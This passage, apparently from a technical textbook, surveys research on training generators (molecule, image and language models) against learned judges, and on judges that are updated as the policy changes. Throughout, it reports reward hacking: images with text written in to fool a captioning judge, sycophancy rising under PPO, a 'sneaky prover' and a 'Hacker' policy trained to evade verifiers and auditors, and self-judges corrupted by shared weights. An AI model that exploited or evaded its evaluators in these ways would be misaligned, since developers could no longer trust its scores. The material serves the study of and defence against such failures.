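One experiment shows how closely training can approach this target. The team removed the drug celecoxib and about 1,800 similar molecules from the training data, trained a new prior, and rewarded similarity to celecoxib with σ = 15. The new prior gave celecoxib a log-probability of −19.2, or about 1 in 220 million, and gave a version without one methyl group −15.2. The score was twice the similarity minus 1, so celecoxib scored 1 and the variant, with a similarity of 0.87, scored 0.74. Adding σ times the score to each log-probability gives nearly equal targets of −4.2 for celecoxib (−19.2 + 15) and −4.1 for the variant (−15.2 + 11.1). After 1,000 updates, each molecule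 made up about a third of the agent's output.

The agent first produced celecoxib after about 400 updates of 128 molecules each, or roughly 51,000 samples. Sampling from the prior alone would have taken hundreds of millions of samples. The score rewarded partial similarity, so training could approach the drug gradually.

The simpler task of generating molecules without sulphur shows why the target includes the prior. The scoring function gave 1 to a valid molecule without sulphur, −1 to one with sulphur and 0 to an invalid string.

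| Method | Sulphur-free | Average molecular weight | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 66% | 371 | Varied molecules |
| REINVENT's agent | 98% | 367 | Varied molecules |
| Policy gradient on the score alone | 98% | 585 | Long carbon chains |
| Policy gradient on the score plus the prior's log-probability | 92% | 232 | Small, simple molecules |

The last method resembles a KL penalty but omits the term that subtracts the agent's own log-probability from the reward. That term favours varied output, and without it the optimum is a single molecule.

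For the task closest to drug discovery, Olivecrona and colleagues used a learned judge, a classifier trained on laboratory measurements to predict whether a molecule acts on the dopamine receptor DRD2. The classifier scored 3,000 batches of 128 molecules during the run, matching the 384,000 evaluations that *Faster and more diverse de novo molecular optimization with double-loop reinforcement learning* (2022) reports for REINVENT. Making and testing that many molecules during training would be impractical.

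The share of molecules that the classifier predicted to be active rose from 2% to 96%. As a separate check, the team had withheld 1,405 known active molecules from both the prior and the classifier. The agent generated about 7% of them, and its chance of producing one was a few hundred times the prior's. This is good evidence that optimisation moved towards real activity, but laboratory data exist only for molecules that chemists had already tested, and the evidence for the rest is the classifier's prediction.

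The design is still in use. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) describes a later version, REINVENT4. The agent still starts as a copy of the prior and the target has the same form, but the score is now a weighted combination of several properties.

### When a second judge disagrees

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz et al., 2019) warns that molecule generators can fail in ways that the usual performance measures miss. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) reproduces the main experiment from that paper but disputes how Renz et al. interpreted it.

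Renz's team split a set of measured molecules into two halves with the same proportion of active ones. They then trained three random forest classifiers, each a collection of decision trees. A molecule's score was the share of trees that predicted it to be active.

- The *optimisation judge* learned from the first half and supplied the score that the search maximised.
- The *model control* learned from the same half with a different random seed.
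- The *data control* learned from the second half.

Three search methods optimised molecules against the first judge. Its scores rose, while the two control scores lagged and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one model or one half of the data, which wouldn't carry over to a laboratory test.

That conclusion assumes the three classifiers agree about ordinary molecules with high scores. Langevin and colleagues tested this by setting aside a tenth of each dataset before training any classifier, adding close chemical variants of those molecules, and scoring them all without any optimisation. Among the molecules that the optimisation judge scored highest, its scores and the data control's already differed by about 0.3. On one dataset, the data control gave less than 0.2 to molecules that the optimisation judge scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

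Separating the two accounts therefore requires comparing optimised molecules with untouched ones that have the same optimisation score. Suppose that untouched molecules scoring 0.5 under the first judge average 0.2 under the data control. If optimised molecules that score 0.5 also average 0.2, optimisation hasn't widened the gap between the two scores. If they average 0.05, the search has found molecules that the first judge overrates more than it overrates untouched ones.

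Langevin and colleagues made this comparison throughout the searches, calculating at each point the range of control scores expected for untouched molecules with the same optimisation scores. The observed control scores never fell below the 95% range, so the judges' earlier disagreement was enough to explain the gap, which is an ordinary effect of selecting on a noisy score.

Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't rule out exploitation. It also needs untouched molecules that score as high as those the search reaches, and few had high scores. The datasets contained only 667 to 842 molecules each, of which 40 to 140 were active.

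In a second experiment, the team made the judges agree beforehand. For one target, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For another, they used forests with more trees and stopped the trees from fitting single molecules. When they ran the same three search methods, the optimisation and control scores stayed close together. But they also started the searches from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample of ChEMBL, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of agreement between judges.

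The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the search exploits the judge, a developer should limit the search, and Renz and colleagues suggested stopping it when the control scores stop rising. If the judges disagree from the start, the developer needs better data or a better model. The first remedy can make the second problem worse, because holding back half of a small dataset to train a control judge weakens the optimisation judge.

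Although the three classifiers agreed in the second experiment, some of the molecules had long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds or strings of repeated rings, which a medicinal chemist would reject. The classifiers had learned to predict activity, not whether a molecule would make a practical drug. Langevin and colleagues conclude that poor chemistry and diverging scores are largely separate problems.

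*Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* (2025) warns that molecules optimised for a score may be harder to synthesise than those from models that only imitate known molecules. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) names reward exploitation as a risk for REINVENT and similar systems, and proposes six layers of evidence, from whether a structure is chemically correct to whether it is ready for drug development. A positive prediction from a second classifier can support a molecule at an early stage, but only a laboratory measurement can confirm its activity.

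### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each of perhaps 50 steps until a picture remains. Reinforcement learning requires the probability of each output, which is impractical to calculate for a finished image because many different sequences of steps could have led to it.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by treating every denoising step as a decision. Their method is called denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The network predicts the centre of a normal distribution, and the sampler draws the next image from it, so the probability of each step has a simple formula. The judge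 scores only the finished image $x_0$, and training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ the image with $t$ steps still to go, and $\theta$ the network's weights. Suppose the random draw at one step makes part of the picture brighter than the network predicted, and the finished image scores above the average for its prompt. The update then shifts the prediction for that step towards the brighter version. Black and colleagues subtract a running average of the scores for each prompt, which serves as the baseline, so DDPO doesn't need a critic.

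"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with several evaluators. One was the size of the compressed image file, and another was an aesthetic judge trained on 176,000 human ratings. For a third, the vision-language model LLaVA described the image, and a program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The original model never succeeded with some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", and these improved only because training on other prompts also changed the shared weights.

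The policies also exploited the evaluators. When rewarded for large files, the model eventually produced only noise, which is hard to compress. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, it wrote the number into the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA treated the text as evidence that there were six.

In another test, the team trained on ImageReward, a judge of human preferences, and tracked the aesthetic judge's score separately. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. Black and colleagues used no KL penalty. For their example images, they picked the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

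### Gradients through the judge

DDPO needs only the judge's number. If the judge is a neural network that takes in an image, training can also use the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise the score. The chain rule carries this information back through the denoising steps to the policy's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta r=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

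Clark et al. and Prabhudesai et al. both proposed methods in 2023 that train an image generator using the gradient of the score. The gradient gives much more detailed guidance for each image than the score alone, but every part of the calculation has to be differentiable. These methods therefore can't use a program that measures file size, or a pipeline in which one model describes the image and another compares the description with the prompt.

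Training on the same gradients can also raise the score without improving the picture, much as researchers construct images that fool a classifier. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports that methods such as Clark and colleagues' are prone to reward hacking, in which the score rises while people judge the images to be worse. Developers often stop training before the images collapse, but this doesn't correct the judge's errors.

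A judge's gradients can also guide sampling without changing the generator's weights. Black and colleagues compared DDPO with universal guidance, which works this way, using 50 images of a wolf. The average aesthetic score was 5.95 for the original model, 6.14 with guidance and 6.63 after DDPO. Guidance took almost two minutes per image, while normal sampling took four seconds.

### Flow models

Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which a network learns the direction and speed at which noise should change into an image. Their samplers usually make no random choices after the initial noise, so the policy has no alternative steps to compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add randomness back:

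$$dx_t=\left(v_t(x_t)-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\right)dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

Here $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise down to 0 for the finished image, $v_t$ is the change the network predicts, and $dw$ is random noise of strength $\sigma_t$. The noise alone would spread the images out. The middle term compensates by moving each one towards more probable images, so the distribution at every stage stays the same as in the original model.

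The policy can now produce a group of different images for each prompt, and GRPO compares their scores. Each step is again a draw from a normal distribution, so the KL divergence from the reference depends only on the squared difference between the two networks' predictions. Training works with 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, which makes it more than four times faster, though the final model still uses 40.

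Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without a KL penalty. Two of the rewards follow fixed rules. GenEval uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects, and the text reward counts errors in the words on a sign. The third, PickScore, is a judge trained on human choices between images. To check for overoptimisation, they scored images from a separate set of prompts with other judges, including DeQA for image quality and ImageReward for human preference. The original model scored 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

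| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task, before → after | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, training on GenEval cut image quality by nearly a third while the reward rose to 0.95. With it, the policy reached the same reward and kept almost all of its image quality, but training took longer.

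Without the penalty, the PickScore policy failed differently. Its images converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. Every quality and preference score still rose, because the judges score each image separately and so don't measure variety. Some of them probably also rate images much as PickScore does, as Liu and colleagues point out.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the two had the same effect on the gold score in language models. The difference may come from what the rewards measure. Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold scores were two estimates of the same overall quality. GenEval checks objects and ignores most of what makes a picture look good, so both attractive and ugly images can earn full marks. Among images with full marks, the penalty favours those the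 original model was more likely to produce, which tend to look better.

Object placement also improved outside the training reward. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relationships, the spatial arrangement score rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and the counting score from 0.59 to 0.68. The quality results are less certain because they come from learned judges. Liu and colleagues also report that the policy still exploits the reward on some prompts.

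Later work has tried to make training more efficient and to preserve variety. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses images from earlier versions of the policy and corrects for the difference between their probabilities under the old and current policies. *GARDO* (2025) finds that image quality can fall when models are trained with Flow-GRPO and similar methods on a text reward. It gives extra weight to diverse samples, partly so that the policy can find good kinds of image that the reference model rarely or never produces. A KL penalty discourages these images along with bad ones.

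*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes reward hacking to rewards that each measure only part of image quality, such as visual appeal or agreement with the prompt. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards during the intermediate denoising steps, so that training depends less on the final score. *PAST* offers only example images as evidence that this reduces reward hacking, and describes the wider problem as unresolved.

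## Updating the judge as the policy changes

Dai and colleagues' comparison with a gold model showed that a frozen judge becomes less accurate as optimisation moves the policy away from the outputs in the judge's training data. This loss of accuracy is the judge's *staleness*. A KL penalty limits staleness by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Developers can also use a *moving judge*, which they retrain on labels for the policy's latest outputs.

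### One round of iterated RLHF

Iterated RLHF repeats the standard pipeline several times. Bai and colleagues adopted it in 2022 because their judges were unreliable at high scores, where they had little data. One round has six steps:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the latest policy.
2. Have labelers choose the better response in each pair.
3. Decide which earlier comparisons to add to the new ones, and train a new judge on the result.
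4. Decide whether the new judge supplies the score alone or together with earlier judges.
5. Choose the weights from which the policy will start.
6. Optimise the policy against the score.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 or 160 million. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

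They first compared ways to combine the comparisons, restarting the policy from the original generator each time. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the generator. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance with every method of combining them.

Updating helps the judge by giving it more relevant data and by giving it more data overall, and the results partly separate these two effects. A judge trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons has no more data than the first judge, so its improvement must come from the data being more relevant. Pooling every comparison gives the fourth judge 4,000, and this worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. A mixture of old and new comparisons, held at a constant size, did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. This suggests that most of the advantage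 of pooling comes from the amount of data.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a judge trained on only 1,000 comparisons is weak from the start. Commercial pipelines start with far more comparisons, so later rounds may add less than they did for Wolf and colleagues.

Combining the judges was less effective than pooling the data. With 70-million-parameter judges, averaging the scores of every judge so far, or averaging their weights into one network, did about as well as using the latest judge alone. With 160-million-parameter judges, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Both methods require running every judge on every response, whereas pooling adds computation only to the judge's training.

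Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring outputs, which influence optimisation the most. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and spread, then compared their full distributions. At high KL divergence, the two distributions moved apart again in every round, fastest in the first.

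### Where the policy restarts

A new judge can correct the old judge's errors, but the old policy has already learned from them. Suppose each round reaches the optimum of the penalised objective. If the second round starts from the first policy, $\pi_1$, and measures the KL penalty from it, the result is

$$\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r_2/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original generator and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two judges' scores. The first judge's scores, with all their errors, still count in full. If the second round restarts from the generator, the result is $\pi_0\,e^{r_2/\beta}$, and the first judge has no direct influence.

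In the earlier worked example, the judge gave D, a bad answer, a score of 5. Suppose the second judge corrects this to 0 and leaves the other scores alone, with β = 1 in both rounds.

| | Second judge's score | Generator | After round 1 | Round 2, restarted | Round 2, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 16.8% | 28.7% | 6.5% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 22.9% | 39.0% | 24.1% |
| C | 2 | 9% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 53.3% |
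| D | 0 | 1% | 41.6% | 0.5% | 16.1% |
| Average score | | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

The continued policy still gives D 16% of the time, although the second judge scores D no higher than A. The second judge would have to score D at −5 to cancel the first judge's error. But continuing also preserves useful progress, since C, the best answer, reaches 53% and the average score is higher than after a restart.

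Wolf and colleagues tried both options and a compromise. The compromise starts each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting weights and its final weights:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

Setting η = 1 continues from the last policy, and a smaller η undoes part of the last round.

Restarting from the generator was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued training without a restart overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies improved every round when comparisons were combined in the same way. The compromise improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger judge, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover.

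Recovery is harder than the formula implies, because training may not find the optimum. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policies' failure to a loss of variety in their outputs. PPO can't readily reinforce good responses that the policy has stopped producing. Near-identical responses also give labelers little to choose between, which presumably makes the next judge worse. Restarting avoids both problems, but each round then has to repeat the useful part of the earlier optimisation.

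### Comparison with generative adversarial networks

Developers can also train the judge and the policy together, alternating small updates to each. The best-known precedent is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network produces images. GAN papers call it the generator, but its weights change in response to a score, so it is a policy in the sense used here. The other network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the policy's images from real ones. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

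$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log(1-D(y))]$$

Here $D(y)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to $y$ being real. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)+\pi(y)}$$

The discriminator gives a score of 0.75 to an image that is three times as likely under the real data as under the policy. If the policy matches the data exactly, every image scores 0.5, and the discriminator can't tell real images from generated ones.

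That outcome is a success for a GAN but would make a judge of quality useless. A discriminator's training labels record only whether an image is real or generated, which the training program can always supply. A judge of preference or correctness has to keep giving high scores to good answers, including those the policy wrote. If a developer trained it to prefer human solutions to the policy's, it would learn to give a correct proof a low score for sounding machine-written. It also couldn't guide the policy beyond the quality of its human examples. A judge that is updated during training therefore needs labels that depend on quality, from people, an answer key or a program that runs tests.

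Joint training can also fail to converge. In the simplest example, one player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, $x$ becomes $x-\eta y$ and $y$ becomes $y+\eta x$. Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$, so the players spiral slowly outwards.

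A policy and a judge could cycle in a similar way. Suppose the policy pads its answers, the judge learns to penalise padding, and the policy switches to flattery. If the judge now trains only on flattering answers, it may stop penalising padding, and the policy can go back to it. Keeping old comparisons in its training data makes this less likely.

Wolf and colleagues borrow a definition of a stable judge for iterated RLHF from research on predictions that change what they predict. A judge is *performatively stable* if optimising a policy against it, labelling the policy's outputs and refitting the judge on them produces the same judge. Repeated refitting converges to such a judge under certain conditions, including that a small change to the judge changes the policy's outputs only slightly. PPO doesn't generally meet that condition. Even a stable judge may be inaccurate on outputs that its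 policy never produces.

### What keeps a moving judge accurate

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small judge, the verifier, alongside two kinds of policy. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that it also accepted. The verifier learned to predict correctness from solutions already known to be correct or incorrect, which kept it accurate. The sneaky prover supplied persuasive errors that the verifier could learn from before the helpful prover made the same ones.

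Over training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people checking solutions under time pressure also became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The improvement on the helpful prover's solutions suggests that solutions a small model can check are also easier for people to check.

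*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a narrower task, because checking every claim in a biography takes a lot of work and nobody can list every test a program should pass. The judge reads the policy's output and names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a birth date or an input that would break the code. An external validator then checks that one point. If the validator confirms the fault, the judge receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. Otherwise the policy receives 1. The paper calls the judge an adversarial critic, but it is unrelated to the critic in PPO.

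One check can stand in for many because an output passes every check exactly when it passes the hardest one:

$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{every check passes}\}=\min_{c}R(x,y,c)$$

$R$ is 1 if output $y$ passes check $c$ and 0 if it fails. The equation holds only if the adversarial critic finds the worst fault, and early in training the critic often doesn't. The policy's factual accuracy fell at first, then rose as the critic improved.

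In eight-sentence biographies written by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the share of facts that were correct according to Wikipedia rose from 0.653 to 0.889. A method that checked every fact reached 0.867 and used about 439,000 checks instead of 77,000. Training against a frozen reward model reached 0.723.

The team also tested whether the critic has to keep learning, and whether the validator has to be right, using the 4-billion-parameter model:

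| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Moving critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

With random verdicts, training made the policy slightly worse than no training. The case for a moving critic is less clear, because the frozen critic gave a slightly higher share of correct facts, the experiment's main measure. Wu and colleagues discount this because the policy reached that share by writing less. With the moving critic, the policy wrote 3.8 more correct facts per biography than with the frozen one, but also 1.1 more incorrect ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false claim does.

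The evidence that the frozen critic became stale is stronger. Soon about 81% of the facts it challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the moving critic late in training. In a similar experiment on code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the moving critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the policy was small. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, it solved 93.3% of problems with the moving critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

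A developer can also train a better judge first, then freeze it. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. Screenshots may not show whether an agent saved a file, so the judge selects what to inspect and uses a frozen helper model to check the live application. The judge learns from tasks whose outcomes a program can determine, and its weights then stay fixed while the agent trains.

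Training raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the true outcomes from 69.6% to 74.1%. The much larger GPT-5.4, given examples but no training, reached 68.7%. Using the trained judge as the reward raised the share of tasks that the agent completed at least once in four attempts by 3.2 percentage points, or nine tasks out of 280. The judge was still wrong about a quarter of the time, so the agent could learn to exploit its errors over a longer run.

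### Training an auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model frozen and train a second model, the Auditor, to detect responses that the reward model overrates. In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model while evading detection, and the Auditor learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from responses that people preferred. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, which contain more information than its final score. In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward model's score, which the Auditor sharply reduces for any response it flags as a likely exploit.

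The first stage is a two-player game, and the team took precautions against cycling. They mixed past exploits that the Auditor had missed into its later training, updated the Auditor only when the Hacker was getting past it, and trained the Hacker against a slowly changing average of recent Auditors.

They tested the method on flattery, excessive length and cheating on programming tests, with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary PPO raised Llama 3.1's rate of sycophancy, here meaning giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate was 36.4%, and the model kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs was less effective, with a rate of 43.1%.

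The Auditor's access to internal activations and its long training against the Hacker seem the more likely reasons for this last difference. Beigi and colleagues instead attribute it to retraining being a one-time repair, whereas the Auditor checks every response throughout training. But the retrained reward model also scores every response, and the Auditor's weights are frozen in the second stage. In that stage, the reward model and the Auditor together form a new frozen judge, which a policy could in principle learn to exploit. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to withstand ordinary training because it has already been trained against a policy that was learning to evade it.

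The positive examples come from human preference data, which the team checked against a separate measure of correctness for each task. The Auditor therefore has an outside signal, but Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures caused by mistakes in the preference data.

### Can both sides settle on the same error?

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. The judge approves a certain kind of mistake, the policy keeps making it, and nothing pushes either to change. The survey cites Wolf and colleagues in support, but their main result suggests the opposite, since the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round.

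When a judge overrates a mistake, the policy makes that mistake more often, so it appears more often in the next set of comparisons. A labeler who recognises the mistake will then correct the judge. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a gold model corrected the judge every round. But they treated the gold model's preferences as the truth, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors that the gold model shared with the judge.

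*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) shows what happens when this outside check is missing. Yang, Liang and colleagues wanted a better detector of claims that a source document doesn't support. They trained a policy to write unsupported claims that were hard for the detector to catch, then trained the detector on those claims. The policy's reward was highest when the detector rarely classified a claim as unsupported.

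The policy can earn that reward most easily by writing a claim that the document does support. The detector correctly accepts the claim, but the training program counts this as a miss and adds the claim to the detector's training data with the wrong label. Yang and colleagues prevented this by giving the reward only if the response left out the known correct answer to the question or named something that appeared in neither the question nor the document. They also penalised empty answers and refusals, which the policy had started to produce instead.

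Without the check on claims, the policy's average reward reached its maximum of 1.0, but none of the ten responses the team read by hand contained an unsupported claim, compared with nine of ten with all the safeguards. Ten responses is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be chance. The method relies on question-answering data with known answers, and the detector's initial training used human labels, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as working without external supervision.

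They also froze the policy to see whether the detector needed a changing opponent. When the policy kept learning, the detector's average score across 11 benchmarks rose from 82.5 to 83.8 and then 84.4 over two rounds. With the same amount of training on claims from a frozen policy, it rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6, below its starting score.

An outside signal doesn't help with errors it shares with the judge. Beigi and colleagues compared their Auditor with a method that finds a reward model's weak points by looking for responses that several reward models score differently, then retrains on them. With that method, Llama 3.1's sycophancy rate was 47.6%, 11 points higher than with the Auditor. They think the reward models had learned the same biases from the same data, and so scored the flattering answers similarly. People can share a judge's errors too. The sneaky prover's solutions,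 for example, made human checkers less accurate. The risk is greater when the labels come from users, who may not check an answer at all, or from the judge itself.

The policy stops producing outputs that the judge underrates, so even a perfect labeler can miss them. Suppose the generator gives one kind of good answer 1% of the time. With two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, labelers would see it about 20 times. If an early judge underrates it and training cuts its probability to 0.01%, they would probably not see it at all, and the next judge would have no new evidence to correct the mistake. Keeping the old comparisons preserves what labelers said about such answers. Restarting the policy from the generator makes these answers common enough to sample again, but the next round's labelers will see them only if the developer collects some comparisons before training makes them rare again.

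## One model as both policy and judge

A judge and a policy are most likely to share errors when one model fills both roles and no labels come from outside. Developers have still tried this because it needs no human comparisons or second model. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, self-rewarding training.

### The self-rewarding loop

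Each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model scores those answers under a judging prompt.
3. The training program pairs a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the first answer to the second.
5. The updated model takes over both roles for the next round.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds with five answers per prompt. Their judge gave each answer one of two verdicts, such as "SAFE" or "UNSAFE", so a prompt produced a usable pair only when the model accepted some of its answers and rejected others.

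Training a model on its own scores could work if it can score good answers highly even when it seldom writes them, because the training can then make those answers more common. The judge also always scores the latest policy's answers, so the comparisons stay up to date. Sharing weights might help too, because learning to solve a kind of problem should make the model better at checking solutions to it.

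Training a model on its own judgments adds no information about what people want beyond what the model has already learned. Since 2024, the same recipe has improved some models and ruined others.

### Exploitation and rewriting

Self-judging can fail in two ways. In judge exploitation, the policy learns to produce outputs that the judge overrates, but the score the judge would give any particular output stays the same. This happened in Zhou's mathematics experiment. In judge rewriting, training the policy changes how the judge scores outputs because the two share weights.

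Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured the two separately. Their main model, Scale-RAE, joins a language model to a diffusion network. It generates an image as a latent, a compact array of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. The language model can score how well the latent matches the prompt, so the system can judge an image without decoding it.

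The experiment crossed two factors. The judge either shared the policy's changing weights or used a frozen copy of the original ones. Its score measured either agreement with the prompt or, as a control, how accurately the model could remove noise added to its own latent. Chen and Pan trained the same policy weights in all four versions for 2,000 steps of GRPO with no KL penalty, and repeated each version with five random seeds. They tested the policies on GenEval, where the original model scored 49.5 out of 100.

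| What the judge scored | Judge's weights | Change in GenEval (points) | Variety of images (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the prompt | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Agreement with the prompt | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Noise removal | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Noise removal | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

When the judge scored agreement with the prompt, its scores rose while quality fell, which Chen and Pan call *self-verifier capture*. The frozen judge could not change, so the 7.6-point loss under it must come from exploitation. The shared judge's extra 1.8-point loss is by itself only weak evidence of rewriting, since similar runs had standard errors of about one point across seeds.

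A fixed test gives much stronger evidence. Before training, Chen and Pan assembled 300 prompts, each with one latent that satisfied it and one that didn't. The original judge had an AUC of 0.812 on this set, and the frozen judge necessarily kept that score. The shared judge's median AUC fell to 0.630, and all five seeds ended between 0.610 and 0.669. Since the test items never changed, the drop must reflect a change in the judge. It lost more than half of its advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5).

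The damaged policies still produced attractive, varied images typical of the original model, but they made mistakes in the content. In one image, a cat that had been looking out of a window turned to face the viewer, and in another, a white truck became a van. Three raters compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made each image. Excluding ties, they judged the original model more faithful to the prompt in 68% of comparisons with the frozen-judge policy and 74% with the shared-judge policy. They showed no detectable preference about how well the images were rendered.

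### Why stopping the gradient doesn't stop rewriting

When the judge's score depends on the same weights θ as the policy, the gradient of the expected score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\theta(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

When one model is both policy and judge, the gradient of the score has two parts. The first makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the second raises the judge's scores for whatever the policy already produces. Developers remove the second part by treating each score as a fixed number, which is called stopping the gradient. Chen and Pan did this in every run, but the shared judge still deteriorated.

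The reason is that the first part also changes θ, and the judge uses the new θ the next time it scores anything. If a training step changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the score of a fixed output $y$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta r(x,y)\approx\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

When the policy and judge share weights, a training step on the policy leaves the judge's score for a picture unchanged, to first order, only if the step is at right angles to the gradient of that score. Suppose a step raises one shared weight by 0.1, and the score of a blurry picture rises by 2 per unit of that weight. The picture's score goes up by 0.2, although raising it was not part of the training objective.

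Changes of this kind are unavoidable with shared weights and are often harmless. For example, adding the same amount to every score in a group has no effect on GRPO. The changes do harm when the judge starts to rank outputs wrongly, which is why Chen and Pan measured AUC instead of the size of the change. Sharing doesn't always do damage, since the shared and frozen versions had almost the same GenEval score in the noise-removal control.

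### A frozen self-judge becomes stale

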